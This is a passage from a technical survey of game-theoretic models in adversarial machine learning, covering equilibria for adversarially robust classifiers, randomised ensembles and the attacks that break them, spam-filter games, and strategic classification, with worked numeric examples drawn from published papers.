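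*Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* proves that this game has an equilibrium for networks of a fixed structure if their parameters are bounded and the loss is continuous. The proof takes a sequence of networks whose worst-case losses approach the lowest possible level. Some of these networks converge to a limit because the parameters are bounded. The limiting network attains the lowest level because the loss is continuous, so it is a best choice for a defender who has to move first.

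The theorem does not establish how low the loss is or guarantee that training will find the network. PGD only approximates the attacker's best response, and training only approximates the defender's best choice. The best network and the attacker's best response to it are also not necessarily a Nash equilibrium, because if the attacker had to keep using that attack, the defender might want to switch to a different network.

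### When a single classifier is enough

The defender would have no reason to randomise if the loss were convex in the parameters, meaning that the loss at the average of two parameter settings is never more than the average of their losses. A defender who uses θ₁ half the time and θ₂ the other half could instead always use (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. The loss at this setting is no higher than the mixture's expected loss on any altered input, so the attacker's best attack does no more harm than before. The same argument works for any mixture, provided the set of permitted parameters is also convex, so that the defender can always use the average. Meunier and colleagues prove that under these two conditions the duality gap is zero even if the defender never randomises.

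Neural networks do not have this property. Reordering a network's internal units can give a second network that performs equally well, but a network with the average of their parameters may perform badly. The 0/1 loss is not convex either, even for a linear classifier, and Meunier and colleagues cite proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for it when inputs are under attack. A nonconvex loss allows a duality gap in pure strategies, though there may not be one in every case.

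### A three-point example

Meunier and colleagues illustrate the gap with data on a line. Half the inputs have the label −1, and all of these are at 0. The other half have the label +1, and these are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers,

f₁(x) = −x − 1/2 and f₂(x) = x − 1/2,

and each answers +1 when its function is positive and −1 when it is negative. So f₁ answers +1 to the left of −1/2, and f₂ answers +1 to the right of 1/2.

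Without an attacker, f₁ misclassifies only the inputs at +1, so its error rate is 1/4. An attacker can make it misclassify every input by moving the inputs at 0 to −1, where f₁ outputs +1, and the inputs at −1 to 0, where it outputs −1. He can leave the inputs at +1 where they are, because f₁ already misclassifies them. The adversarial risk of f₁ is therefore 1, and by symmetry so is that of f₂.

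Now suppose the defender tosses a coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. The attacker can still move every input labelled +1 to 0, where both classifiers output −1. But moving an input at 0 to the left fools only f₁, and moving it to the right fools only f₂, so he succeeds on those inputs half the time. The adversarial risk of the mixture is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

The attacker also needs to randomise if he moves first. If he always moves the inputs at 0 to the right, the defender can reply with f₁ and classify them correctly, which cuts her loss to 1/2. If he tosses a coin for each of them, each classifier gets half of them wrong, and her loss is 3/4 whichever she chooses. So with these two classifiers the value of the game is 3/4. In pure strategies, the defender loses 1 if she moves first and 1/2 if the attacker does, a duality gap of 1/2.

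This case for randomising depends on the defender having only these two classifiers. Suppose she can also use a constant classifier that outputs −1 for every input. Under any attack, it is wrong on all the inputs labelled +1 and right on all the others.

| Attacker's chance of success | f₁ | f₂ | Even mixture | Always −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs at 0, label −1 (half the data) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
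| Inputs at −1, label +1 (a quarter) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs at +1, label +1 (a quarter) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial risk | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

No classifier can achieve an error below 1/2, because the attacker can move every input to 0. The classifier then receives the same input every time, while the true label is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. Any answer, fixed or random, is therefore wrong half the time. The constant classifier and this attack form a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, so the duality gap is zero and the defender does not need to randomise.

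The constant classifier would work poorly in practice. When nobody attacks, its error rate is 1/2, the mixture's is 1/4, and a classifier that outputs +1 at both ends of the line makes no errors. The adversarial risk doesn't measure accuracy on unattacked inputs, because it is calculated as if every input were under attack.

### Attackers who pay for their changes

In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether any single classifier could be optimal against every attack. They studied binary classification and let the defender choose any classifier that depends on the sign of a continuous function, a far larger set than the example's f₁ and f₂.

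The game can have a trivial equilibrium if the attacker isn't penalized for changing inputs. Suppose the two classes form overlapping bell curves on a line, and the classifier draws its boundary midway between them. The attacker pushes every input towards the boundary as far as the limit on changes allows. The curves move closer together, but the best boundary stays where it was, so neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

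Pinot and colleagues considered this attacker unrealistic because he alters inputs even when doing so achieves nothing. Their main model penalizes him by a weight λ between 0 and 1 times either the share of inputs he alters or the average distance he moves them. They prove that with either penalty, the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

When the penalty is on the share of inputs altered, the attacker moves inputs near the boundary across it and leaves the others alone. The strip they leave then contains only inputs of the other class, which the classifier was already getting wrong, so the defender would do better to change the classifier's answer there. Once she does, the old attack is no longer the attacker's best response, so retraining against one attack always leaves the classifier open to another.

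Pinot and colleagues conclude that an attack designed to work on an unknown classifier is always strictly less effective than one tailored to a known classifier. This doesn't follow from the lack of an equilibrium alone. In a game with infinitely many strategies, the two attacks can be equally effective in the limit even though one player has no strategy that achieves that value.

Their second theorem is that a mixture can beat any fixed classifier h₁ in this game. The defender finds the best attack on h₁, trains a second classifier h₂ as the best reply to that attack, and chooses between the two at random. In a small example, the attacker can beat the original classifier on eight points. Training against the attack protects five of them but exposes four others, which leaves seven vulnerable. Against the even mixture, the attacker always succeeds on two of the original eight points and succeeds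 half the time on the other six and on three new ones, for an average of 6.5.

The theorem requires the probability α of using h₁ to be greater than both λ and 1 − λ, where λ is the attacker's penalty per altered input. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so the penalty outweighs the expected gain. Some of the mixture's benefit therefore comes from discouraging such attacks. Because the theorem concerns errors minus the attacker's penalties, it doesn't show that the mixture makes fewer errors under attack than every fixed classifier.

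Pinot and colleagues then tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one network adversarially, trained a second one in the ordinary way on attacks against the first, and used the second for 20% of inputs. They attacked the mixture with a version of PGD that raises the average loss of the two networks and can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Under attack, the mixture's accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network and 0% for an undefended one. Without an attack, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single adversarially trained network.

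### When both sides randomise

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Meunier and colleagues showed that, for any set of classifiers, the duality gap is zero when both sides can randomise. Their theorem requires only mild conditions on the loss, which the 0/1 loss satisfies for ordinary neural networks. The minimax theorem from the previous section assumes finitely many pure strategies, so it does not apply directly. Meunier and colleagues instead describe an attack by the distribution of altered inputs it produces. The set of these distributions is convex and compact, which means roughly that an average of two attacks is also an attack and that a sequence of attacks cannot converge to something outside the set.

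The attacker always has an optimal strategy in this game. The defender also has one if her set of classifiers is finite or meets some further conditions. Otherwise, she may only be able to get as close as she likes to the best possible result.

An attacker who knows the defender's mixture doesn't need to randomise, because he can pick the change most likely to succeed for each input. He benefits from randomness only if he has to commit first, as with the coin toss for the inputs at 0. So the theorem shows that moving second gives the attacker no advantage against a defender who mixes optimally, but the value of the game can still be high. In the version of the example with f₁ and f₂, the defender loses three quarters of the time even when playing optimally.

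The optimal mixture is hard to find because the attacker's best response to a mixture is usually NP-hard to compute. Meunier and colleagues give algorithms with guarantees for mixing a fixed list of classifiers, and a heuristic for training several networks together. On CIFAR-10, their mixtures of networks were a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four, and they say the experiments took too much computation to support precise conclusions. Xie and colleagues later developed an algorithm that also adjusts the networks' parameters, and proved that an idealised version of it converges to a mixed equilibrium. The idealised version updates a whole probability distribution continuously, whereas the actual program keeps a small number of networks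 and updates them in steps.

### A better-suited attack

The 13-point gain that Pinot and colleagues measured did not hold up. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the attack used to measure it was badly suited to mixtures.

That attack follows the gradient of the average loss. For two linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that each step is the same as an ordinary PGD step against a third classifier, which the defender may not be using. Suppose a step north would fool the first classifier and a step east would fool the second. The averaged gradient points north-east, and a step of the same length in that direction may fool neither. The input then appears safe, although a step either north or east would have fooled the defender half the time.

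Their own attack, ARC, considers the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most often. For each, it adjusts the change to the input to fool that classifier too, and keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. For mixtures of linear classifiers with two classes, they prove that ARC always finds a harmful change if one exists and all the classifiers label the original input correctly. For neural networks, which are not linear, ARC uses a linear approximation at each step and has no such guarantee.

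Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the mixtures using the method of Pinot and colleagues and tested them on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-20, a small network, the mixture was 61.1% accurate under the averaged attack and 40.7% accurate under ARC. A single adversarially trained network was 45.7% accurate under ordinary PGD, so the mixture did better than the single network under the averaged attack but worse under ARC. They found the same reversal across five kinds of network, four image datasets and two measures of perturbation size.

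When Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC throughout and varied how often the defender used each network, accuracy was highest when she always used the first one. So the single network's advantage over the mixture was not just the result of facing a weaker attack. The experiments show that these particular mixtures were worse than a single network, not that every mixture would be.

The averaged attack was adaptive but still gave the wrong answer, because in practice an attack only provides an upper limit on the defender's accuracy, and a better attack can lower that limit.

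### Replacing a mixture with a fixed classifier

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the adversarial risk of a mixture equals the average adversarial risk of its members minus the average "matching penny gap". For a given input, this gap is the probability that the defender draws a classifier the attacker could fool if he knew which one it was, minus the highest probability of success he can achieve with a single change to the input. The name comes from a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

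In the three-point example, the members' average risk is 1. At 0, the attacker could fool either classifier if he knew which one was drawn, but any single change fools only one of them, so the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. At the other two points, moving to 0 fools both, so the gap is zero. Half the data is at 0, so the average gap is 1/4 and the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, as before.

A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the amount by which the members' average risk exceeds the best member's risk. This helps to explain the ResNet-20 results. The second network had no adversarial training of its own, so it was probably easy to fool, and the defender used it about one time in ten. Even if it failed every time, the first network alone would give the mixture an accuracy of about 0.9 × 45.7%, or 41%. ARC reduced the mixture's accuracy to 40.7%, which suggests that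 the gap was close to zero and the second network added almost nothing.

The same paper proves that, with two classes, a fixed classifier can always do at least as well as a randomised one. If the classes are 0 and 1, and h(x) is the probability that the randomised classifier answers 1 for input x, then each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a fixed classifier that answers 1 when h(x) is greater than t. The theorem is that the average adversarial risk of these fixed classifiers, over all thresholds, is no higher than the risk of the randomised one, so at least one of them must do at least as well as the randomised classifier.

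To see why, suppose the defender draws t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then uses the fixed classifier with threshold t. This gives the answer 1 with probability h(x), as before. If the true label is 0, the attacker wants to raise h, and the change that raises it most is the best one for every t. If the true label is 1, he wants to lower h, and the same reasoning applies. The defender therefore gains nothing by hiding t, and may as well choose the best threshold and keep it.

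In the three-point example, with −1 as class 0 and +1 as class 1, this method finds the constant classifier. The even mixture outputs +1 with probability 1/2 at both ends of the line and never in the middle. A threshold below 1/2 gives a fixed classifier that outputs +1 at both ends and has an adversarial risk of 1. A threshold of 1/2 or more gives the constant classifier −1, which has a risk of 1/2. The average of these two risks is 3/4, which equals the mixture's risk.

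The fixed classifier may lie outside the defender's original set. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that it is a weighted vote when the defender mixes a finite number of classifiers. They also show that mixing cannot help if the set is closed under unions and intersections, meaning that for any two classifiers in the set, the set also contains one that answers +1 when either does and one that answers +1 only when both do. The set containing only f₁ and f₂ is not closed under intersections. Since f₁ and f₂ never both answer +1, their intersection is the constant classifier that never answers +1, which is not in the set.

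This theorem does not contradict the result of Pinot and colleagues. Their attacker is penalized for each change, so a mixture can discourage attacks by making them less likely to succeed, whereas here attacks carry no penalty. A mixture also takes less computation than a vote among several networks, because the defender runs only one network per input instead of all of them.

### Three or more classes

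The argument about thresholds fails when there are more than two classes, because the attacker can push an input towards any of several wrong answers, and the best direction may depend on the draw. For example, suppose three equally common inputs, each from a different class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2ε. The attacker can move any two to the midpoint of the side between them, but cannot move all three to the same point.

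A fixed classifier gives one answer at each midpoint, so it can be right about only one of the two inputs that the attacker could have moved there. An input is safe only if the classifier is right about it at both midpoints the attacker can move it to. Any two inputs share a midpoint, so at most one of the three is safe. The attacker can therefore make any fixed classifier wrong on at least two of the three inputs, and the classifier's adversarial risk is at least 2/3.

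At each midpoint, a randomised classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability. Each input is then misclassified half the time, so the risk is 1/2. No fixed classifier can match this, however rich the set it is chosen from. The problem cannot arise with two classes, because two of the three inputs would share a label and the midpoint between them could take that label.

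Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study such cases for data concentrated on separate points. They treat the defender's task as a set packing problem, which means choosing the best set of items that do not conflict. They identify three conditions on how the data points are arranged that must all hold for randomising to help, and construct several examples in which it significantly reduces the lowest achievable adversarial risk. Because the examples are constructed, they do not show how often real data meets the conditions or how large the benefit would be.

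### If the attacker sees the draw or tries again

As with the guard, all of these gains depend on the attacker not seeing the draw. For a mixture μ, the adversarial risk is

R(μ) = E_(x,y) [ sup_{x′: D(x, x′) ≤ ε} E_{θ∼μ} ℓ(θ; x′, y) ].

The expectation over θ is inside the supremum, so a single x′ has to work against the whole mixture. If the attacker can see the draw, he can pick a different x′ for each θ, and the expectation moves outside. The risk is then the average of the members' own adversarial risks, which is never lower than the best member's. In the three-point example, the risk goes back up from 3/4 to 1. The matching penny gap is this increase in risk when the attacker learns the draw.

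An attacker who can try repeatedly does not need to see the defender's random draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) let the attacker query the classifier without limit, but they measure the average error over many inputs. They contrast this with a model by Lucas and colleagues, in which the attacker has N independent attempts and needs only one to succeed. If a change to the input works with probability q on each attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. In the three-point example, q is 1/2 for an input at 0, so ten attempts give the attacker a more than 99.9% chance of success.

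Tossing the coin once and using the same classifier for every attempt would not help the defender. The attacker could try moving the input to the left and, if that failed, would know that moving it to the right would work.

Fixed classifiers don't have this weakness, because if no permitted change to an input fools the classifier, trying again won't help. In the triangle, the randomised classifier has a risk of 1/2 against a single attempt, compared with 2/3 for the best fixed one. Two independent attempts raise the randomised classifier's risk to 3/4, which makes the fixed one the better choice.

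### When the loss is only a stand-in for errors

The results so far assume that the game is zero-sum. In practice, training programs cannot minimize the 0/1 loss directly, because a small change to the parameters usually leaves it the same, so there is no indication of which change would reduce it. They instead minimize a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, most commonly cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class.

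Robey and colleagues argued in 2023 that the surrogate suits the defender but not the attacker. Minimising a loss that is always at least as high as the error also limits the error, but maximising that loss may not cause an error at all. Suppose an attacker can change an image in two ways. After the first change, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. After the second, it gives the true class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55. The cross-entropy is higher after the first change, at 0.92 compared with 0.80, but only the second makes the network misclassify the image. Training against an attacker who maximises cross-entropy would prepare the network for the first change instead of the second. Robey and colleagues therefore proposed giving the two players different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

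The attacker could instead maximise the margin, which is the highest score the network gives to any wrong class minus its score for the true class. The network is wrong when the margin is positive, so an attacker who maximises it will cause an error whenever one is possible. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* uses the margin as the loss for both players and claims that the equilibrium network then has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with the same structure. This seems unlikely to hold in general, because the defender minimises the average margin. A network with a worst-case margin of −10 on half the inputs and +1 on the other half averages −4.5, so the defender would choose it over a network with a worst-case margin of −1 on every input, even though only the first network can be made to misclassify anything.

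## How does the equilibrium change when attacks cost money and false alarms cost the defender?

When attackers have something to lose, the defender may be able to deter them. If spammers lose money on blocked messages, a provider that commits to a strict enough filter can make spam unprofitable and do better than if both sides moved simultaneously. False alarms limit how strict the filter can be, since a stricter filter also blocks more legitimate mail.

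### A filter that deters spammers

Most attackers in the previous section could change an input at no cost up to a set limit, and they gained whatever the defender lost. Spammers and fraudsters have aims that conflict with the defender's without being their exact opposite. A card fraudster who keeps his charges small to avoid an alert also steals less. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, point out that someone who steals account details by email wants to make as much money from them as possible, while the email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms.

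Suppose there is one unit of would-be spammers and one unit of legitimate senders, and the filter can't tell their messages apart. The provider chooses only the probability b of blocking a message. A spammer gains 1 if his message is delivered, loses 0.25 if it is blocked, and gets 0 if he doesn't send it. The provider loses 4 for each unit of spam it delivers and 1 for each unit of legitimate mail it blocks.

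A spammer who sends expects to gain (1 − b) − 0.25b = 1 − 1.25b, which is positive if b is below 0.8. If a share s of the spammers send, the provider loses 4s(1 − b) + b.

In simultaneous play, b must be 0.8. If it were lower, every spammer would send, and the provider would want to block everything. If it were higher, no spammer would send, and the provider would want to block nothing. The provider is willing to choose 0.8 only if blocking slightly more mail would save exactly as much as it costs, which requires 4s = 1, so a quarter of the spammers send.

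| Provider's strategy | Spammers who send | Loss from spam | Loss from false alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to blocking nothing | All | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Blocks 80% in simultaneous play | A quarter | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Commits to blocking 80% | None | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Commits to blocking everything | None | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The provider blocks the same share of mail in the second and third rows, but it loses less if it has committed. Without a commitment, it would stop filtering if the spam stopped, so in equilibrium there must be enough spam to make the filter worth running. A committed provider keeps filtering even after the spam stops.

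If the provider blocks exactly 80%, spammers are indifferent between sending and not sending, and the provider would lose 1.6 if they all sent. It can avoid this risk by blocking 81%, in which case it would lose 0.81.

The benefit of commitment depends on how much a blocked message costs the spammer. If it costs him nothing, he will send whenever a message might get through, so the provider can deter him only by blocking everything. The provider then loses 1, the same as in simultaneous play. If a blocked message costs him 1 instead of 0.25, blocking half of all mail is enough to deter him, and commitment reduces the provider's loss to 0.5.

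A real filter can tell many spam messages from legitimate ones, so it doesn't have to block mail at random. The spammer has to decide whether to send a message and how to disguise it.

### One round of adaptation

An early model of this decision came from Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*. Their filter uses naive Bayes, a method that treats the words in a message as independent of one another once you know whether it is spam. The filter gives each message x a score,

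log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ_i log [P(x_i | spam) / P(x_i | legitimate)],

where x_i is the message's i-th feature, such as whether it contains a particular word. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam, and the filter blocks the message if the score is above a threshold.

The threshold for blocking a message depends on the cost of mistakes. In the experiments, a correct decision was worth 1, a missed spam message cost 1, and a blocked legitimate message cost 10, 100 or 1,000. With a cost of 10, the expected value of blocking is P(spam) − 10P(legitimate) and that of delivering is P(legitimate) − P(spam), so blocking is better only if spam is more than 5.5 times as likely as legitimate mail. With a cost of 1,000, spam has to be more than 500 times as likely.

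The spammer knows all this and looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold. Suppose his advertisement scores 3 points too high and each added word costs him 1. If "seminar" lowers the score by 2, "syntax" by 1.5 and every other word by less than 1, the cheapest disguise is to add those two words. When changes differ in cost, finding the cheapest set is an NP-hard version of the knapsack problem, but by rounding the scores he can solve it quickly and as precisely as he likes. He uses the disguise if it costs less than he gains from delivery.

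The filter then replies to this strategy. Let A(x) be the message the spammer sends when his original is x. The probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′ is now

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ_{x: A(x) = x′} P(x | spam).

The new filter replaces the old P(x′ | spam) with the total probability of all the spam messages that would end up as x′, including x′ itself if the spammer would leave it unchanged. The advertisement with "seminar" and "syntax" added now looks suspicious, because it is the best disguise for a common kind of spam. The plain advertisement looks less suspicious than before, because a spammer would have disguised it.

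Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 from each spam message delivered, enough to pay for about 20 changed words or 200 added characters. These are the results when a false alarm cost the defender 10.

| Spammer's strategy | Spam missed by original filter | Spam missed by new filter | False alarms, original / new |
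|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported | 2 / not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 | 2 / 0 |
| Adds words, paying by the character | 477 | 94 | 2 / 0 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 / 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the original filter. The new filter missed about as many spam messages as the original had missed before the attack. The new filter also produced fewer false alarms than the original, because it no longer had to block some legitimate messages that looked like undisguised spam.

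This is one round of best responses, not an equilibrium. The spammer responds to the original filter and the new filter responds to him, but he cannot then respond to the new filter. The 93 missed messages therefore measure how well the filter does against an attack it predicted exactly. This is a weak test by the standard for adaptive attacks that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

Dalvi and colleagues stated a theorem about equilibrium without giving the proof. If every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible, the game has a Nash equilibrium that can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But the players would need to know the exact probability of every message. In general, the number of possible filters is enormous. Even five yes-or-no features allow 32 different messages, which can be labelled in more than four billion ways.

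When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers added words typical of legitimate mail, but once enough spam contained those words, they no longer helped it pass the filter. The spammers then dropped them, which made the words typical of legitimate mail again. For simplicity, the spammer in these rounds treated each new filter as if it were naive Bayes, so the cycle doesn't prove that the full game has no equilibrium.

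### When the equilibrium is unique

Brückner and colleagues made the equilibrium easier to find by restricting the filter and treating messages as points that senders can move by any distance. The filter has a list of weights w, one for each feature, and it blocks a message x when the weighted sum w·x is positive. The other player stands for all senders, legitimate and abusive, and turns each training message x_i into x′_i. The filter chooses w to minimise

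Σ_i c_i ℓ_F(w·x′_i, y_i) + (ρ_F / 2) ‖w‖²,

while the senders choose the altered messages to minimise

Σ_i d_i ℓ_S(w·x′_i, y_i) + (ρ_S / 2n) Σ_i ‖x′_i − x_i‖².

Here y_i indicates whether message i is spam, n is the number of messages, and c_i and d_i measure how much message i matters to the filter and to the senders. The loss ℓ_F is high when the filter makes a mistake, and ℓ_S is high when the filter gives a message a high spam score. The last term in each line is a penalty. A larger ρ_F penalizes the filter more for relying heavily on particular words, and a larger ρ_S penalizes the senders more for altering messages.

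The game has at least one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies if both losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. Neither side then needs to randomise, as with the convex losses in the previous section.

The equilibrium is unique under three further conditions. First, the two losses must curve by the same amount at every score, which limits how much the players' interests can differ. Second, the product of ρ_F and ρ_S must be large enough. In one version, called Nash logistic regression, a product of at least 1 is enough if all messages matter equally. So if spammers can alter messages cheaply, the filter has to keep its weights small. Third, either each message must matter equally to both players, or the cost of altering one message must not depend on how the senders alter the others.

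Uniqueness matters because the players could otherwise prepare for different equilibria. In the airport security games, this was not a problem because any equilibrium strategy for the defender formed an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker. In this game, a mismatch can cause arbitrarily large losses for both sides.

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) contained an earlier uniqueness theorem, but its proof was faulty. Christian Kanzow discovered the error before joining them for the 2012 paper. The 2012 paper's conditions are sufficient for a unique equilibrium but may not be necessary. In tests on email, repeated searches still found the same equilibrium when the product of ρ_F and ρ_S was a quarter of the required level, but some searches failed or found different equilibria when it was much lower.

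Brückner and colleagues tested their filters on four collections of email, each with about 75,000 to 170,000 messages. They used the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks, and is 1 for a perfect filter. On mail from a commercial provider, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 when senders changed nothing and 0.912 when they made the equilibrium changes. Nash logistic regression scored 0.924 and 0.925 in the same two cases, which is 0.033 lower than ordinary logistic regression in the first and 0.013 higher in the second.

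They also trained filters on old mail and tested them on real mail from later periods. Across the four collections, Nash logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in five. It also beat a filter designed for the worst case in 57 comparisons and lost in five. The advantage shrank as training data grew, and training could take up to 150 times as long as for the ordinary filters.

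These later messages are better evidence than simulated attacks because real spammers wrote them, but those spammers had never encountered the filters in the experiment. The results therefore show that the Nash filters performed better as mail changed over time, but not how well they would have worked against spammers trying to evade them.

### When the filter commits first

A Nash filter is risky if spammers can test messages on their own accounts before sending them. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore modeled a filter that commits to its weights before the senders respond. Choosing the weights requires working out the senders' best response to every possible set. Such problems are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear, but Brückner and Scheffer found a simpler form for cases where the senders have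 a smooth, convex loss and can move a message to any point in feature space.

In these cases, the best way to alter a message is to move it in the direction that lowers its spam score fastest. If the senders' loss is the score itself and all messages matter equally, every score falls by the same amount,

κ = ‖w‖² / ρ_S.

The filter can allow for altered messages by requiring a larger safety margin for spam. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier, is normally trained to place both classes at least one unit from the boundary. The Stackelberg version requires 1 + κ on the spam side and 1 − κ on the legitimate side, where κ grows as altering messages becomes cheaper.

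A model that also shifts the scores of legitimate mail is unrealistic, because most people don't write emails with a spam filter in mind. In another version of the model, senders care much less about lowering a score that is already low. When the penalty for altering messages was small, they added or removed about 32 words in the average spam message and only three in the average legitimate one.

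Brückner and Scheffer tested this second version on the same four collections. It did significantly better than an ordinary SVM in 69 comparisons and worse in six. Against Nash logistic regression, it had 16 wins and 14 losses, so assuming that senders could see the filter's weights made little difference. A Stackelberg filter designed for senders who wanted to cause it as much harm as possible did much worse, losing to the Nash filter by 57 to 2. On these collections, modeling the senders' goals realistically mattered more than modeling the order of moves correctly.

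### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

In the model of Brückner and colleagues, filters have a fixed form and the defender doesn't need to randomise. Dritsoula and colleagues instead let the defender choose any rule for labelling a finite set of possible inputs. They found that the defender usually has to randomise, but only over a simple set of rules.

The attacker gains a reward R(v) from input v and loses c_d if the defender detects him. The defender loses R(v), gains c_d if she detects him, and loses a further amount for each false alarm. She doesn't know whether she faces an attacker or an ordinary user, whose behaviour doesn't depend on what she does.

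An attacker who uses several inputs must expect the same payoff from each, so R(v) − c_d π(v) has to be constant across them, where π(v) is the probability of detection. The defender must therefore detect attacks with higher rewards more often. She can do this by drawing a threshold t at random and flagging every input whose reward is at least t. With N possible inputs there are 2^N possible rules, but she needs to consider only N + 1 thresholds.

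Suppose a malicious app can earn 1, 2 or 3 by showing light, medium or heavy deceptive advertising before the app store reviews it. Removing the malicious app costs its owner 4 and gains the store 4, because the store can give the space to a better app. Removing an honest app costs the store 8. Honest and malicious apps are equally common, and 60% of honest apps show light advertising, 30% medium and 10% heavy.

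| Amount of advertising | Reward to attacker | Honest apps | Malicious apps in equilibrium | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 30% | 60% | 1/4 |
| Heavy | 3 | 10% | 20% | 1/2 |

The attacker expects a payoff of 1 from each option. The store removes medium and heavy advertisers a quarter of the time, only heavy advertisers another quarter of the time, and nobody otherwise. Medium advertising is three times as common as heavy advertising among both malicious and honest apps. Dritsoula and colleagues show that this is a general pattern, in which attackers imitate ordinary users but concentrate on the most rewarding inputs. If they used one of these inputs more often, the store would always flag it.

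Many standard classifiers, such as logistic regression, have a decision boundary whose shape is fixed regardless of what the attacker wants. In this model, the defender sorts inputs by their value to an attacker, so she has to know the attacker's rewards.

Dritsoula and colleagues also show that their game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, because the defender's losses from false alarms don't depend on what the attacker does, and every other gain for one side is a loss for the other. The defender therefore gains nothing by committing to a strategy first.

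In the spam example, the provider gains from moving first because the 0.25 that a spammer loses on a blocked message benefits nobody. Suppose instead that the provider gained 4 for every 1 the spammer lost, the same rate at which it loses when he gains. In simultaneous play, a fifth of the spammers would then send, and the provider would lose 0.8, the same as if it had moved first. So the advantage of moving first comes from attacker losses that don't benefit the defender.

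Dritsoula and colleagues say their model does not fit ordinary spam filtering, because a spammer earns nothing from a message that nobody sees. It suits fake news and malicious apps better, since these can earn money before anyone removes them. The model also requires the penalty to be the same for every attack, so it does not cover tax fraud if the fine depends on the amount hidden.

### Publishing the rule

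In some settings the people being classified have a right to know the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a school that selects applicants by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

In their model, the defender publishes a classifier, and each person may then change their features from x to y at a known cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person who would be rejected will change their features if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The defender wants to classify people by their original features. Honest applicants can also change their features, unlike the legitimate senders in the model of Dalvi and colleagues.

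Suppose the school wants families who already own more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. A family will then buy up to 39 books to qualify. If the school asks for 101 books, every family that started with at least 62 will qualify. If it asks for 140, only families that started with at least 101 will qualify, and these are exactly the families it wanted. But many of them had to buy books they didn't need, and the school's objective doesn't include this expense.

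Hardt and colleagues found a fast method that gets as close as desired to the defender's best possible accuracy when costs are separable, meaning that

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

With such costs, everyone who wants to be accepted aims for the accepted state with the lowest c₂. If that value is m, a person ends up accepted exactly when c₁(x) is greater than m − 2. Any published rule, however complicated, therefore acts as a single threshold on c₁, so the defender only has to learn the best threshold from past examples.

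The best threshold may still be a poor classifier. If c₁ measures how easily a family can afford books and has little to do with ability, no published rule will reliably select able students. The method is nearly optimal for a defender who must commit publicly, but it cannot prevent the loss caused by applicants' ability to change their features. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that good classification may sometimes require secrecy.

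For general costs, even getting reasonably close to the best accuracy is NP-hard. This remains true when the cost behaves like a distance, meaning it is the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct route.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute of a review. For example, removing a link to malicious software would defeat the review's purpose. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard SVM even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong.

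### When the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs

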